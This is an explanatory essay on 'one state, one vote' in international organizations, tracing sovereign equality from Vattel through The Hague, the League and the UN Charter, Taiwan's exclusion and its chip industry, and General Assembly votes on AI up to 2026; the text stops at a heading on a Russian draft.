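# One state, one vote: equal voting in international organizations and in a body for AI

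## How equal voting among states came about

Equal voting, or "one state, one vote", gives each member state of an international organization one vote of equal weight. The United Nations General Assembly and the assemblies of most UN agencies use this rule. China and Nauru, a Pacific island state of roughly 12,000 people, each have one vote in the General Assembly. Some organizations give members unequal votes. At the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, votes depend largely on the size of a member's economy, as the research group Forethought explains in *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026).

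Governments usually defend equal voting by appealing to sovereign equality, the legal principle that all states have the same standing in international law, whatever their size or power. The principle does not obviously lead to equal voting. Jurists declared states equal long before states had organizations to vote in, and when states did begin to vote together, equality mainly meant that any one of them could block a decision.

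### Equality in law, a seat and a vote

The word "equality" covers several different things here, and arguments about international organizations often slide from one to another.

Equality before international law means that the same rules apply to every state. Nauru could sue Australia at the International Court of Justice over the mining of its phosphate lands, despite being much smaller. An equal seat is the right to sit in an organ on the same terms as every other state. All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, but only fifteen sit in the Security Council, and five of those (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold permanent seats. An equal vote means that each state's vote also counts the same. Every IMF member appoints a governor to the Fund's plenary board, but the governor of a large economy casts many times the votes of a small one.

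A state can therefore have full equality in court but no seat in the bodies that make decisions, or have a seat but much less influence than other members.

### The voting rules

The effect of an equal vote depends on how votes are counted. Suppose that five of ten states vote yes on a proposal, three vote no and two abstain. Under a simple majority, which requires more yes votes than no votes and ignores abstentions, the proposal passes. A two-thirds majority requires at least two yes votes for every no vote, so the proposal would need six supporters and fails. If one opponent abstains instead, the proposal gets its two-thirds majority, five to two, with the same number of supporters.

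Unanimity requires every participating state to agree to a proposal. Under consensus, the chair asks whether any state formally objects, and if none does, the proposal passes without a vote, even if some states oppose it.

Governments also look at voting rules very differently when the result is binding. A recommendation asks them to act but leaves them legally free to refuse. Members are legally obliged to carry out a binding decision, so a government that votes against one and loses must either act against its own judgement or break the law.

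### Vattel's dwarf and giant

The political scientists Viola, Snidal and Zürn (2015) trace sovereign equality back through the early modern jurists, from Hugo Grotius in 1625 to Emer de Vattel in 1758. Vattel, a Swiss jurist, argued in *The Law of Nations* that nations are naturally equal because they consist of men, who are naturally equal in their rights and obligations. Nations, he reasoned, live side by side as free persons would in a state of nature, with no ruler above them. He held that strength makes no difference, since "A dwarf is as much a man as a giant", and a small republic is as sovereign as the most powerful kingdom. He concluded that whatever is lawful for one nation is lawful for every other.

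The nations in Vattel's theory do not vote or deliberate together. Each judges for itself what its duty requires, and the others must tolerate its conclusion unless it infringes their "perfect" rights, the ones they may enforce. On this point Vattel disagreed with Christian Wolff, the German philosopher whose system he was adapting for a wider public. Wolff had imagined a republic of all nations with something like a civil law. Vattel replied that a civil society needs an authority able to command its members and compel those who refuse, and that no such authority exists among nations.

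Read strictly, his argument rules out majority decisions, because a majority with power over the minority is such an authority. But he also held that a nation stays free only as long as it "has not voluntarily submitted" to others, and that treaties bind the parties that make them. His argument therefore allows a state to sign a treaty in which it promises to abide by other states' votes.

The analogy also has a weakness, because the dwarf and the giant are one person each, while the republic and the kingdom may have very different populations. If the equality of nations rests on the equality of men, it is not clear why a million men should count for as much as fifty million.

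### One vote each at The Hague

In practice, the great powers dominated nineteenth-century diplomacy. At the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15 they "agreed among themselves and legislated for the rest of Europe", as the American lawyer James Brown Scott put it in Hill, d'Estournelles de Constant and Scott (1908), *The Second Hague Peace Conference*. The two peace conferences at The Hague worked differently. Tsar Nicholas II called the first, which brought together 26 states in 1899. The second, in 1907, had 44, because the invitation now extended to nearly all of Latin America. Joseph Choate, who led the American delegation in 1907, recalled in his lectures, *The Two Hague Conferences* (Choate, 1913), that every state had one vote. He noted that Russia nevertheless cast two, because Montenegro had adopted Russia's delegates as its own.

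The states had equal votes, but a majority could not bind the rest. In his introduction to Choate's lectures, Scott described the conference as a diplomatic body, in which agreement had to be unanimous, unlike a parliament, where a majority suffices. The conference proposed texts to the nations, and each state was bound only by what it later approved. Elihu Root, the American secretary of state, had instructed his delegates that the object was "agreement, and not compulsion".

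When the delegates voted on compulsory arbitration, a promise to submit certain legal disputes to outside judgement, thirty-two states voted in favour, nine voted against and three abstained. The proposal still failed because the conference required practical unanimity before it would include a convention in its final act. A proposal to protect private property at sea in wartime won 21 votes to 11 in committee but got no further, since several of the most important naval powers opposed it. The conference applied the rule somewhat flexibly. Hill and colleagues record that a declaration against dropping explosives from balloons passed with eight states opposed. Still, equal votes under a rule of near-unanimity did not especially favour small states. Scott blamed the defeat of the arbitration treaty primarily on Germany, a great power that the rule had protected from the majority.

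Small and large states did quarrel over judges. The conference of 1899 had created a Permanent Court of Arbitration, but only its list of jurists was permanent. Each state named up to four, and the parties to a dispute picked their arbitrators from the list. In 1907 the United States, with Germany and Britain as co-sponsors and France in support, wanted a court with standing judges. Scott (1916), in *The Status of the International Court of Justice*, wrote that the obstacle was the number of seats. Forty-four states had a claim to a judge, a workable court had room for about fifteen, and nobody found a satisfactory way to fill those seats without leaving some states out.

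On 5 September 1907, Choate reviewed the schemes for appointing judges to the court. One draft provided for seventeen judges over twelve years. The eight states with the greatest interests at stake would each have a judge on the bench throughout. Every other state would also appoint a judge, who would sit for one to ten years depending on the state's population, territory, commerce and probable business before the court. Choate thought this respected equal sovereignty because every state appointed a judge. States given short terms thought it an insult to their dignity. Under a counter-scheme based on equality in all respects, every state would appoint a judge, and the judges would sit in three alphabetical groups of fifteen, each for three years at a time. Critics replied that this left the composition of the court to chance and deprived every nation of a voice for six years out of nine.

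Ruy Barbosa, the head of Brazil's delegation, led the resistance to the great powers' plan. According to the legal scholar Liliana Obregón, he objected that it would write the world's hierarchies into an institution and lead to deadlock and an arms race. *Ruy Barbosa*, an obituary in the *American Journal of International Law*, called him the embodiment of equality for small states everywhere. Janssen (2024), drawing on diplomatic correspondence and the conference record, argues that Brazil took up sovereign equality to compete for status. Doing so gave Barbosa the leadership of a Latin American coalition and, paradoxically, improved Brazil's relations with the United States. This seems a fair correction to the heroic account, but it doesn't weaken the legal argument, because a principle can serve the ambitions of those who invoke it and still be a reason to block a plan that violates it.

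On 18 September Choate complained that Barbosa would accept no plan but his own, and proposed electing the judges. Each state would nominate a judge, each would vote for fifteen names, and the fifteen with the most votes would form the court. This was one state, one vote in a pure form, and some delegates now feared "coalitions of small powers against the great". Choate called such fears imaginary and said it mattered little to him whether his own country had a judge. He did not persuade the conference, which approved thirty-five articles on the court's organization, jurisdiction and procedure but left the choice of judges to later diplomacy.

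Simpson (2004), in *Great Powers and Outlaw States*, treats 1907 as a moment of "extreme equality" that broke with the great-power management of the previous century. The deadlock over how to choose judges lasted until 1920, when the solution was to have two organs of the new League of Nations vote separately: the Assembly, where every member sat, and the smaller Council, where the great powers had permanent seats. A judge needed a majority in both.

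### Unanimity in the League of Nations

According to Forethought, majority voting began in the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, through which states coordinated matters such as post and telegraphs. Diplomats still held on to unanimity, but it was impractical in the unions, whose powers were so limited that states were willing to give up a veto. The unions' delegates also tended to be technical experts, who were readier than diplomats to accept defeat in a vote.

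The League of Nations, which began work in 1920, kept unanimity for political decisions. Article 5 of its Covenant required decisions of both the Assembly and the Council to have the agreement of all the members represented at the meeting. The article's second paragraph, reproduced in *The League of Nations and Unanimity*, allowed a majority to settle matters of procedure, including the appointment of committees to investigate particular questions.

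Critics complained early on that the unanimity rule would paralyse the organization. *The Future of the Covenant*, a pamphlet of the time, answers them by citing the rule's exceptions. When a dispute came before the Council, a recommendation was valid if all the members other than the parties agreed to it, so no state could veto a finding in its own dispute.

In 1933, the Assembly adopted a report in which it refused to recognize Japan's seizure of Manchuria. Under that exception, Japan could not block the report by voting no, because it was a party to the dispute. The voting rules worked as the League's founders had designed them, but Japan, a major power, kept Manchuria and left the League.

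### The bargain of 1945

The governments that planned the United Nations wanted an organization able to act, so they gave up the League of Nations' general rule of unanimity. That rule had given every state a veto, which protected the largest as much as the smallest. Under majority rule, an equal vote is only one vote toward a majority. The United Nations began with 51 members, so the 26 smallest could in principle outvote the 25 largest, whatever share of the world's people, money or weapons the 25 had.

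Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, two American law professors whose work Forethought summarizes, describe the choice of a voting rule as one between two kinds of cost. Strict rules have high decision costs because so many states must agree, while loose rules have high exploitation costs because the majority can make the minority worse off. Majority rule therefore makes it easy to pass decisions but hard to recruit states that expect to be outvoted. In 1945, those were chiefly the United States and the Soviet Union.

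In the Moscow Declaration of October 1943, the United States and the Soviet Union had nevertheless joined Britain and China in calling for a general international organization based on "the sovereign equality of all peace-loving states". The phrase was reassuring, but nobody had settled what sovereign equality required.

In a 1944 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who had emigrated to the United States, argued that majority decisions are compatible with the sovereign equality of states. Lawyers commonly inferred from sovereign equality that nothing could bind a state without its consent, and therefore that international bodies had to decide unanimously. Kelsen argued that equality means states have the same duties and rights under the same conditions. It concerns how law applies to states, not how many of them must agree before a body can decide. He also argued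 that a state gives its consent when it ratifies the treaty that sets up the organization. If that treaty provides for majority decisions, the state has already accepted the procedure, so losing a later vote does not violate its equality.

Vattel's idea of voluntary submission became the basis for a theory of international organization in which states remain equal under majority rule because they have consented to it. The argument is hard to fault as law, but small states had reason to be wary of it, because the same reasoning can justify weighted votes, permanent seats and vetoes. Large states worried that consent given once, at ratification, would cover decisions that nobody could foresee at the time. A government that expects to be in the minority therefore has good reason to fight over the voting clause before it signs.

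The fight over the veto began among the great powers. Four of them drafted a plan at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, in the late summer and autumn of 1944. They agreed on an Assembly of all members and a Security Council with permanent seats for themselves, but not on whether a permanent member could veto action in a dispute to which it was a party. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed that such a member would have to abstain when the Council dealt with peaceful settlement but would keep its veto over sanctions and force. A great power could therefore block enforcement in its own disputes, which the League's Covenant had tried to prevent.

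At the San Francisco conference, between April and June 1945, smaller states led by Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, challenged the veto. Evatt accepted the veto over enforcement but wanted to remove it from peaceful settlement, so that one power could not prevent the Council from even trying to conciliate. Other delegations sent the sponsors a long list of written questions about the veto's scope. The great powers gave explanations but conceded almost nothing. They made clear that there would be no organization without the veto, and Evatt's amendment failed.

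The San Francisco conference gave each delegation one vote and required a two-thirds majority on questions of substance. A little over a third of the delegations could therefore have blocked the Yalta formula, and far more than a third disliked it. They did not block it because they thought an organization without the United States or the Soviet Union would be worse than an unequal one.

The resulting Charter gives each side its own organ. Article 2(1), which Viola and colleagues cite as the modern statement of the principle, bases the organization on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". Under Article 18, each member has one vote in the General Assembly, and majorities decide. On most subjects the Assembly can only make recommendations, the main exception being the budget, which it controls.

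The Security Council has the power to bind members, who agree under Article 25 to carry out its decisions. Article 27 gives each Council member one vote but then removes much of that equality. Except on procedure, a decision needs nine votes out of fifteen (originally seven out of eleven), and no permanent member may vote against it. The text requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the Council has long not treated an abstention as a veto. The Assembly cannot change this arrangement by its own vote, because an amendment under Article 108 needs two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent ones.

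The international lawyer Gerry Simpson calls this "legalised hegemony". In *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* (2013), he repeats his definition of the term as the existence of a powerful elite of states whose superior status the minor powers recognize as a political fact, and who draw from it constitutional privileges, rights and duties. Members of the elite behave roughly as equals among themselves, as the five permanent members do with their identical vetoes. The definition is useful because it separates hegemony from bullying. Strong states can always ignore weak ones, but in 1945 they obtained a legal right to do so on questions of war and peace, and the weak states ratified it. Simpson's chapter on San Francisco, *The Great Powers, sovereign equality and the making of the United Nations Charter*, describes how the practice gained legitimacy there despite the reluctance and anxieties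 of weaker states.

Neither side thought it had given up sovereign equality. The San Francisco committee that discussed the phrase listed its elements as equality in law, the rights that go with full sovereignty, respect for a state's territory and independence, and the duty to honour international obligations. The list did not include an equal vote, and neither did the General Assembly's 1970 restatement of the principle in its declaration on friendly relations among states. *Sovereign Equality* (Koskenniemi and Kari, 2020) begins with the question of why a principle already in the Charter needed restating.

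Equal voting spread, though it never became universal. By Forethought's rough count, about 45 per cent of international organizations after the Second World War used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted votes. These figures leave out much of the variation within organizations, since many, including the UN, apply different rules in different organs.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable current AI models, revives the problem of 1907 and 1945 in a narrower form. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of these models, with computing power and money that few other countries can match. The draft court of 1907 had eight privileged states and the Charter has five, while frontier AI has two leading states, which are rivals. In an assembly with equal votes, these two would have two votes out of nearly two hundred, so states without such models would cast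 almost every vote on the rules for frontier AI. A unanimity rule would give every state a veto, including the United States and China. Under a bargain like the Charter's, the other states would have to vote for their own lower rank, as they did at San Francisco, and each of the two leaders would have to accept the other's veto.

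## Who gets a vote: statehood, membership and Taiwan

Under equal voting, only an organization's members have a vote, regardless of the population or industry of the governments outside it. Taiwan has about 23.5 million people and makes more advanced processors than any other economy, but it has no vote in the UN General Assembly or any UN agency.

The UN admits only states, and its existing members decide which applicants qualify. The World Health Organization (WHO), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the UN's other specialized agencies have their own treaties and admission rules. A UN member can join most of them by accepting the treaty, while an applicant outside the UN usually has to win a vote first, as Palestine did at UNESCO in 2011.

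The best-known legal test of statehood, from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, requires a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to deal with other states. Taiwan appears to meet it, though some jurists object that Taipei still calls itself the Republic of China and has never formally claimed to be a separate state. Jurists also disagree about whether an entity that passes the test is already a state or becomes one only when others recognize it. These disputes hardly affect who gets a vote, because governments decide whom to admit and mostly go by recognition. *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts the number of countries that have diplomatic relations with Beijing at 183.

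Governments have also made exceptions to the rule when it suited them. Ukraine and Byelorussia were Soviet republics, not independent states, but the bargain of 1945 gave them their own seats. Moscow therefore controlled three votes in the Assembly, much as Russia had cast Montenegro's vote at The Hague.

### The votes of 25 October 1971

The Republic of China, whose government is now in Taiwan, was a founding member of the UN and held China's permanent seat on the Security Council. In 1949 the Communists won the Chinese civil war and proclaimed the People's Republic in Beijing. The defeated government moved to Taiwan but kept the seat until 1971.

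From 1961, Taiwan kept China's seat partly because of a voting rule. Article 18 of the Charter requires a two-thirds majority for "important questions", and the Assembly can add to the Charter's list by simple majority. The United States and its allies had the Assembly declare that any change in China's representation was an important question. In 1970, more states voted for Beijing than against for the first time, by a margin of two, but the two-thirds rule kept it out.

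The following year Albania and its co-sponsors again proposed to seat Beijing and remove Taipei. The United States now accepted a seat for Beijing but wanted to keep one for Taipei too. It proposed requiring a two-thirds majority only for a measure that would deprive the Republic of China of representation.

The verbatim record of the UN General Assembly's *1976th Plenary Meeting* shows that the United States lost its majority within a single meeting. The Assembly first agreed, by 61 votes to 53, to vote on the American procedural draft before the Albanian one. It then rejected the American draft by 59 votes to 55, with 15 abstentions. Six states that had supported the United States on the order of voting did not support the draft. Ireland voted against it, and Belgium, Italy, Morocco, the Netherlands and Tunisia abstained. If all six had voted for it, the draft would have passed by 61 to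 58.

George Bush, the American ambassador and later president, then tried to delete the words expelling Taipei's representatives. The Assembly's president ruled that voting had already begun, so Bush asked for a separate vote on those words. The Assembly refused his request by 61 votes to 51. Taipei's delegation announced that it would take no further part. The Assembly then adopted the Albanian text, as Resolution 2758, by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions.

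Judging by the roll calls, the fight over the threshold seems to have made a difference, even though 76 out of 111 is just over two-thirds. Only 59 of the 76 states had opposed the two-thirds requirement; twelve had abstained on it and five (Ghana, Israel, Mexico, Portugal and Rwanda) had voted for it. Tunisia's delegate said he was backing the Albanian text because the two-thirds draft had failed. Once Beijing was clearly going to win, voting against the text would have hurt relations with Beijing and achieved little. If the other seventeen states had abstained on the Albanian text, the result would have been 59 to 35, short of two-thirds.

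The delegates also disagreed about what kind of decision they were taking. Honduras called it the expulsion of a member, which under Article 6 requires persistent violation of the Charter and a recommendation from the Security Council, where Taipei held a veto. Senegal answered that the UN had 131 members and would still have 131 afterwards, because two delegations were claiming one seat. On this view, the American plan to seat both broke the rules, since it would add a member without the Council's recommendation. The legal category therefore determined how many votes Beijing needed and whether Taipei could block it.

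### What the resolution settled about Taiwan

In Resolution 2758 the Assembly recognized Beijing's delegates as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations" and expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", Taiwan's leader, from the UN and its related organizations. The text does not contain the names "Taiwan" or "Republic of China".

Beijing reads Resolution 2758 as settling the representation of all China, including Taiwan. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that the UN accepts only sovereign states, so Taiwan, as part of China, has no right to send representatives. The ministry says the resolution deliberately left out the name "Republic of China" because including it would have conceded that such a government still existed. It also cites opinions from the UN's legal office that treat Taiwan as a Chinese province "with no separate status".

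Taiwan's government replies that the resolution does not mention Taiwan and so cannot have decided who represents its people. The United States, which has recognized Beijing since 1979, similarly holds that the Assembly decided who occupies China's seat, took no position on sovereignty over Taiwan, and left Taiwan free to take part in the UN's work.

On the text alone, Taipei and Washington have the better argument. The 1971 debate also counts against Beijing's claim that an overwhelming majority accepted Taiwan as part of China. Senegal, Tunisia and Ghana all voted for the resolution. Senegal's delegate said that Beijing was the sole representative of the Chinese people but doubted that its authority should automatically extend to the island. Tunisia's delegate said that Taipei's loss of China's seat should not prejudge Taiwan's future, and Ghana's said that the Assembly was dealing with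 two entities. But Taipei's own delegation had weakened the case for a separate seat by insisting repeatedly, according to Sierra Leone's delegate, that China was one and indivisible and that Taiwan belonged to it.

UN practice has since followed Beijing's reading of Resolution 2758. When Taiwan applied for membership under its own name in 2007, the Secretariat returned the application and cited the resolution. A different reading would not have gained Taiwan membership, because China can veto any application in the Security Council.

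### Observer and guest

An organization can invite Taiwan as an observer without admitting it as a member. Observers at the World Health Assembly, the WHO's plenary body, may attend and speak but not vote. *WHO members reject proposal to invite Taiwan to participate in annual assembly* (Le Poidevin, 2026), a Reuters report, says Taiwan attended from 2009 to 2016. For most of that time its president was Ma Ying-jeou, who signed trade and tourism pacts with China. Beijing began blocking Taiwan's attendance in 2017, after voters had elected Tsai Ing-wen, who would not agree that Taiwan and the mainland were both part of "one China". Neither the WHO's constitution nor Resolution 2758 had changed in the meantime.

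Each year, Taiwan's diplomatic allies propose inviting it to the World Health Assembly. In May 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ally proposal fails, keeping Taiwan out of WHA*, two allies spoke for the proposal and China and Pakistan spoke against it, and the Assembly's president then left it off the agenda. Taiwan has now missed ten Assemblies in a row. China cited Resolution 2758 and a 1972 Health Assembly resolution that gave Beijing China's place in the WHO. Palau's health minister answered that Taiwan's absence delays information sharing and weakens disease surveillance.

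Taiwan has had even less access to ICAO, which sets the technical standards for international flight. The head of Taiwan's aviation authority attended the 2013 Assembly as a guest of the Council's president, under the name "Chinese Taipei". ICAO did not repeat the invitation in 2016, although Taiwan manages a busy block of international airspace. Before the September 2025 Assembly, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025) urged ICAO by letter to invite Taiwan. On the opening day, the American transport secretary, Sean Duffy, called for Taiwan's inclusion in technical work "regardless of politics", as Taipei Times (2025) reported. Taiwan remained excluded, and the next regular Assembly is not due until 2028.

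### Taiwan's chips

Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chip production depends on which chips count as advanced. The OECD's *The chip landscape*, which lists the island as "Chinese Taipei", counts processors with features nominally smaller than 20 nanometres. In September 2025 factories in Taiwan had the capacity to process 1.55 million wafers (the discs that factories cut into chips) a month for such processors, against 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China, with all wafer sizes converted to eight-inch equivalents. TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) estimated that Taiwan had 66 per cent of contract manufacturers' capacity for chips at 16 nanometres and below in 2024, and forecast that this would fall to 55 per cent by 2027.

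AI chips come from the small, most advanced part of that range. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD use processes of 3 to 5 nanometres, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, with data to the end of 2025, reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC has the vast majority of capacity at 3 nanometres. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department estimated that TSMC made over 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, as cited in News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world's chips* (2026).

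These last figures are for TSMC as a whole, and some of its production has moved abroad. Its first factory in Arizona is running and a second was due to receive its machines in late 2026, according to TrendForce. Work on an Arizona plant for advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory, was only expected to begin this year. SemiMedia reports a forecast that the United States will have about 28 per cent of advanced capacity by 2030. Taiwan's lead will probably shrink, but an AI body founded now would have to deal with it for years.

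If such a body wanted to know how many AI chips exist and who has them, the easiest place to count would be the factory. The OECD's data include only 48 plants in the world that can make advanced processors, and inspectors could compare what each plant ships with what buyers later declare. Without access to Taiwan, the body would have to start counting at ports and data centres, after the chips have been dispersed, and rely on what importing governments report. Factory records are also a check on buyers, who sometimes hide their identity. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made component in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company that American export controls barred TSMC from supplying; the order had apparently come through another firm.

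China's membership would not make up for Taiwan's absence. Beijing claims to represent Taiwan but does not govern it, so it cannot let inspectors into factories there.

A body for AI could partly make up for Taiwan's absence. The largest designers of AI chips are American, so the US government could report what they order. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, much of which comes from South Korea, a UN member, so a count of memory could serve as a rough check on the number of processors. Nuclear inspection is a more direct precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency removed the government in Taipei after 1971 but still inspects nuclear sites in Taiwan, under agreements that involve the United States.

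So Taiwan could be inspected without being a member. But it would then be opening its most valuable factories, and the trade secrets in them, under rules on which it had no vote. Taiwan accepted a similar arrangement for its nuclear reactors, where it depended on American supplies and protection. With chips, it has more to lose and more bargaining power. China would also have to tolerate an arrangement that dealt directly with Taiwan's government.

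### Membership without statehood

Some organizations avoid the question of statehood by admitting members that are not states. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is open to any state or "separate customs territory" that runs its own external trade policy. Taiwan joined in January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, three weeks after China. Such members have a full vote, although the WTO almost always decides by consensus. Hong Kong and Macau are also members as separate customs territories, so the People's Republic has three votes in the WTO and Taiwan has one.

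The members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum on trade and growth, are called "economies". Taiwan joined in 1991 as Chinese Taipei, together with China and Hong Kong. Each economy has a seat, but APEC works by consensus rather than by voting, and its commitments are voluntary.

Fisheries bodies go furthest in adapting their rules to Taiwan's situation. Taiwan has one of the world's largest distant-water fishing fleets, and catch limits for Pacific tuna would achieve little if that fleet ignored them. The treaty behind the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission therefore lets a "fishing entity" that agrees to be bound by its rules take part in the commission's work, including its decisions. Taiwan takes part as Chinese Taipei and can vote when consensus fails. The South Pacific's fisheries commission has a similar arrangement.

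The case for such a clause in an AI body is much the same as for tuna, because rules that leave out the main producer will not work well. A treaty could admit any "economy" or "chip-producing entity" that accepted its obligations, with or without a vote. Beijing might not agree. It has accepted Taiwan in trade and fishing bodies under names that do not imply statehood, but advanced chips are central to its rivalry with the United States. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026, admits only states, so Taiwan cannot join under any of the names it uses elsewhere.

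## How the General Assembly counts votes, and how it has voted on AI

The 193 member states of the General Assembly, each with one vote, began voting on AI in 2024. Their record is the most direct evidence of how an assembly with equal votes handles AI. In the votes described below, the United States has repeatedly lost, usually with few other states on its side, while China has either voted with the majority or abstained.

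### The count under Article 18

Article 18 of the Charter lists the "important questions" that need a two-thirds majority: recommendations on peace and security, elections to the Security Council and some other organs, the admission, suspension and expulsion of members, the trusteeship system, and the budget. All other decisions need a simple majority, including a decision to add a question to the list, as the Assembly did in 1961 with the question of China's seat.

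Abstentions do not count towards either threshold, but a state that abstains does count towards the quorum, which for any decision is a majority of the members, or 97 states. In theory the Assembly could adopt a resolution by one vote to none with 96 abstentions.

Many drafts start in one of the Assembly's six main committees, where every member also has a seat and a vote. The First Committee handles disarmament and security, and the Second handles economics and development. A committee decides by simple majority, even on an important question. The draft then goes to the plenary, where the thresholds of Article 18 apply. Most governments vote the same way both times, but the tallies shift a little because some delegations miss a vote or change their votes.

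The Assembly adopts a text by consensus unless a member asks for a vote. Any member can demand a recorded vote, which makes each state's choice public. A state that objects can therefore force a vote, but it cannot block the decision alone.

### The record since 2024

The table lists the Assembly's main decisions on AI from March 2024 to November 2026. Tallies give votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

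| Date | Subject | Result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Consensus | Lead sponsor | Co-sponsor |
| 1 July 2024 | Building AI capacity in developing countries | Consensus | Supported | Lead sponsor |
| 26 August 2025 | Creation of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue (Resolution 79/325) | Consensus | Did not ask for a vote | Supported |
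| 6 November and 1 December 2025 | Military AI | Committee 166–5–5; plenary 167–5–5 | Against | In favour |
| 6 November and 1 December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | Committee 115–8–44; plenary 118–9–44 | Against | Not against |
| 1 December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | Plenary 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |
| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the scientific panel | Plenary 117–2–2 | Against | In favour |
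| November 2026 | Russian draft on the panel and the Dialogue | Committee 79–57, with 42 or 47 abstentions | Opposed | In favour |

For several of these votes, the UN's press summaries list only the states that voted no or abstained. China is on neither list for the votes on military AI and the panel's appointment, so the table counts it in favour. For the vote on nuclear command, the summary lists the nine states that voted no but not the 44 that abstained, so China may have abstained.

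### Agreement in 2024 and 2025

The United States introduced the first AI resolution, in March 2024. In a speech quoted in UN News' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), its ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, called on members to close the digital gap within and between nations. According to the Morning Star, a British newspaper, 123 countries co-sponsored the text, including China. In July China introduced its own draft, on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, and the United States supported it. The two leading AI powers could endorse each other's texts fairly easily because neither text required them to give up anything.

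In September 2024 the members agreed in a declaration, the Global Digital Compact, to create two bodies for AI. After months of negotiation, described in CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the Assembly settled the details on 26 August 2025 in Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025). One body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on existing research into AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a recurring meeting at which governments and others discuss policy.

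Iraq spoke that day for China and the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries. Its delegate said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but had not given up its priorities, which were help with building capacity and a real part in making the rules. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus and stressed the panel's scientific independence.

The United States let the text through, although it was willing to oppose a text alone. On the same morning, according to the United Nations' press summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the American delegate demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost it by 114 votes to 1.

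### Military AI

The first recorded votes in the table concern weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea introduced a resolution on military AI in 2024, and in 2025 they proposed a follow-up that mainly added three days of informal talks in Geneva. The Dutch delegate told the First Committee that the sponsors wanted to move step by step, without assuming a fixed endpoint, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the follow-up.

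The United States had voted for the 2024 version, but a year later its delegation said that the text risked becoming a first step towards "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Klare links the change to President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. This explanation seems right, because an informal meeting with no agreed endpoint is a small addition to a text that the United States had already accepted.

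The United States voted no because it feared global control over AI. Russia, which had already opposed the 2024 version, voted no for different reasons. Its delegate objected to "an exclusively Western approach" based on responsible use, a concept he said humanitarian law does not recognize. He also argued that the sponsors exaggerated the risks, since AI in weapons could reduce errors. Iran said it would abstain because it was too early to say that existing law fully applied to AI, and because a few countries must not monopolize the technology.

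In a more pointed text on nuclear weapons, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists nine states that voted no in the plenary: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Almost all the states that voted yes have no nuclear weapons, while six of the nine states that do have them voted no, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal.

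A resolution like this arguably counts as a recommendation on peace and security and so needs a two-thirds majority. The 118 yes votes were 93 per cent of the 127 yes and no votes, and if all 44 abstaining states had voted no, the resolution would still have had more than two-thirds, at 118 to 53.

The Assembly encouraged more talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and asked the parties to a weapons convention to finish drafting elements for a possible agreement. The United States voted against, along with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. China abstained, as did Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

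### Appointing the scientific panel

The Assembly had created the panel by consensus, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the 40 people the Secretary-General had recommended. Its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and stay out of technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

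Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU and fifteen other states, including Australia, Canada, South Korea and Israel, which had voted with the United States on military AI ten weeks earlier. Seventy-two members neither voted nor abstained.

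Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. It repeated the group's demand for "comprehensive international frameworks" that include developing countries. China's delegate asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. In these statements, neither delegate asked for limits on what the leading developers may build.

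Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated, citing his reported ties to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against him without withholding support from the other 39 experts.

### The Russian draft of November 2026

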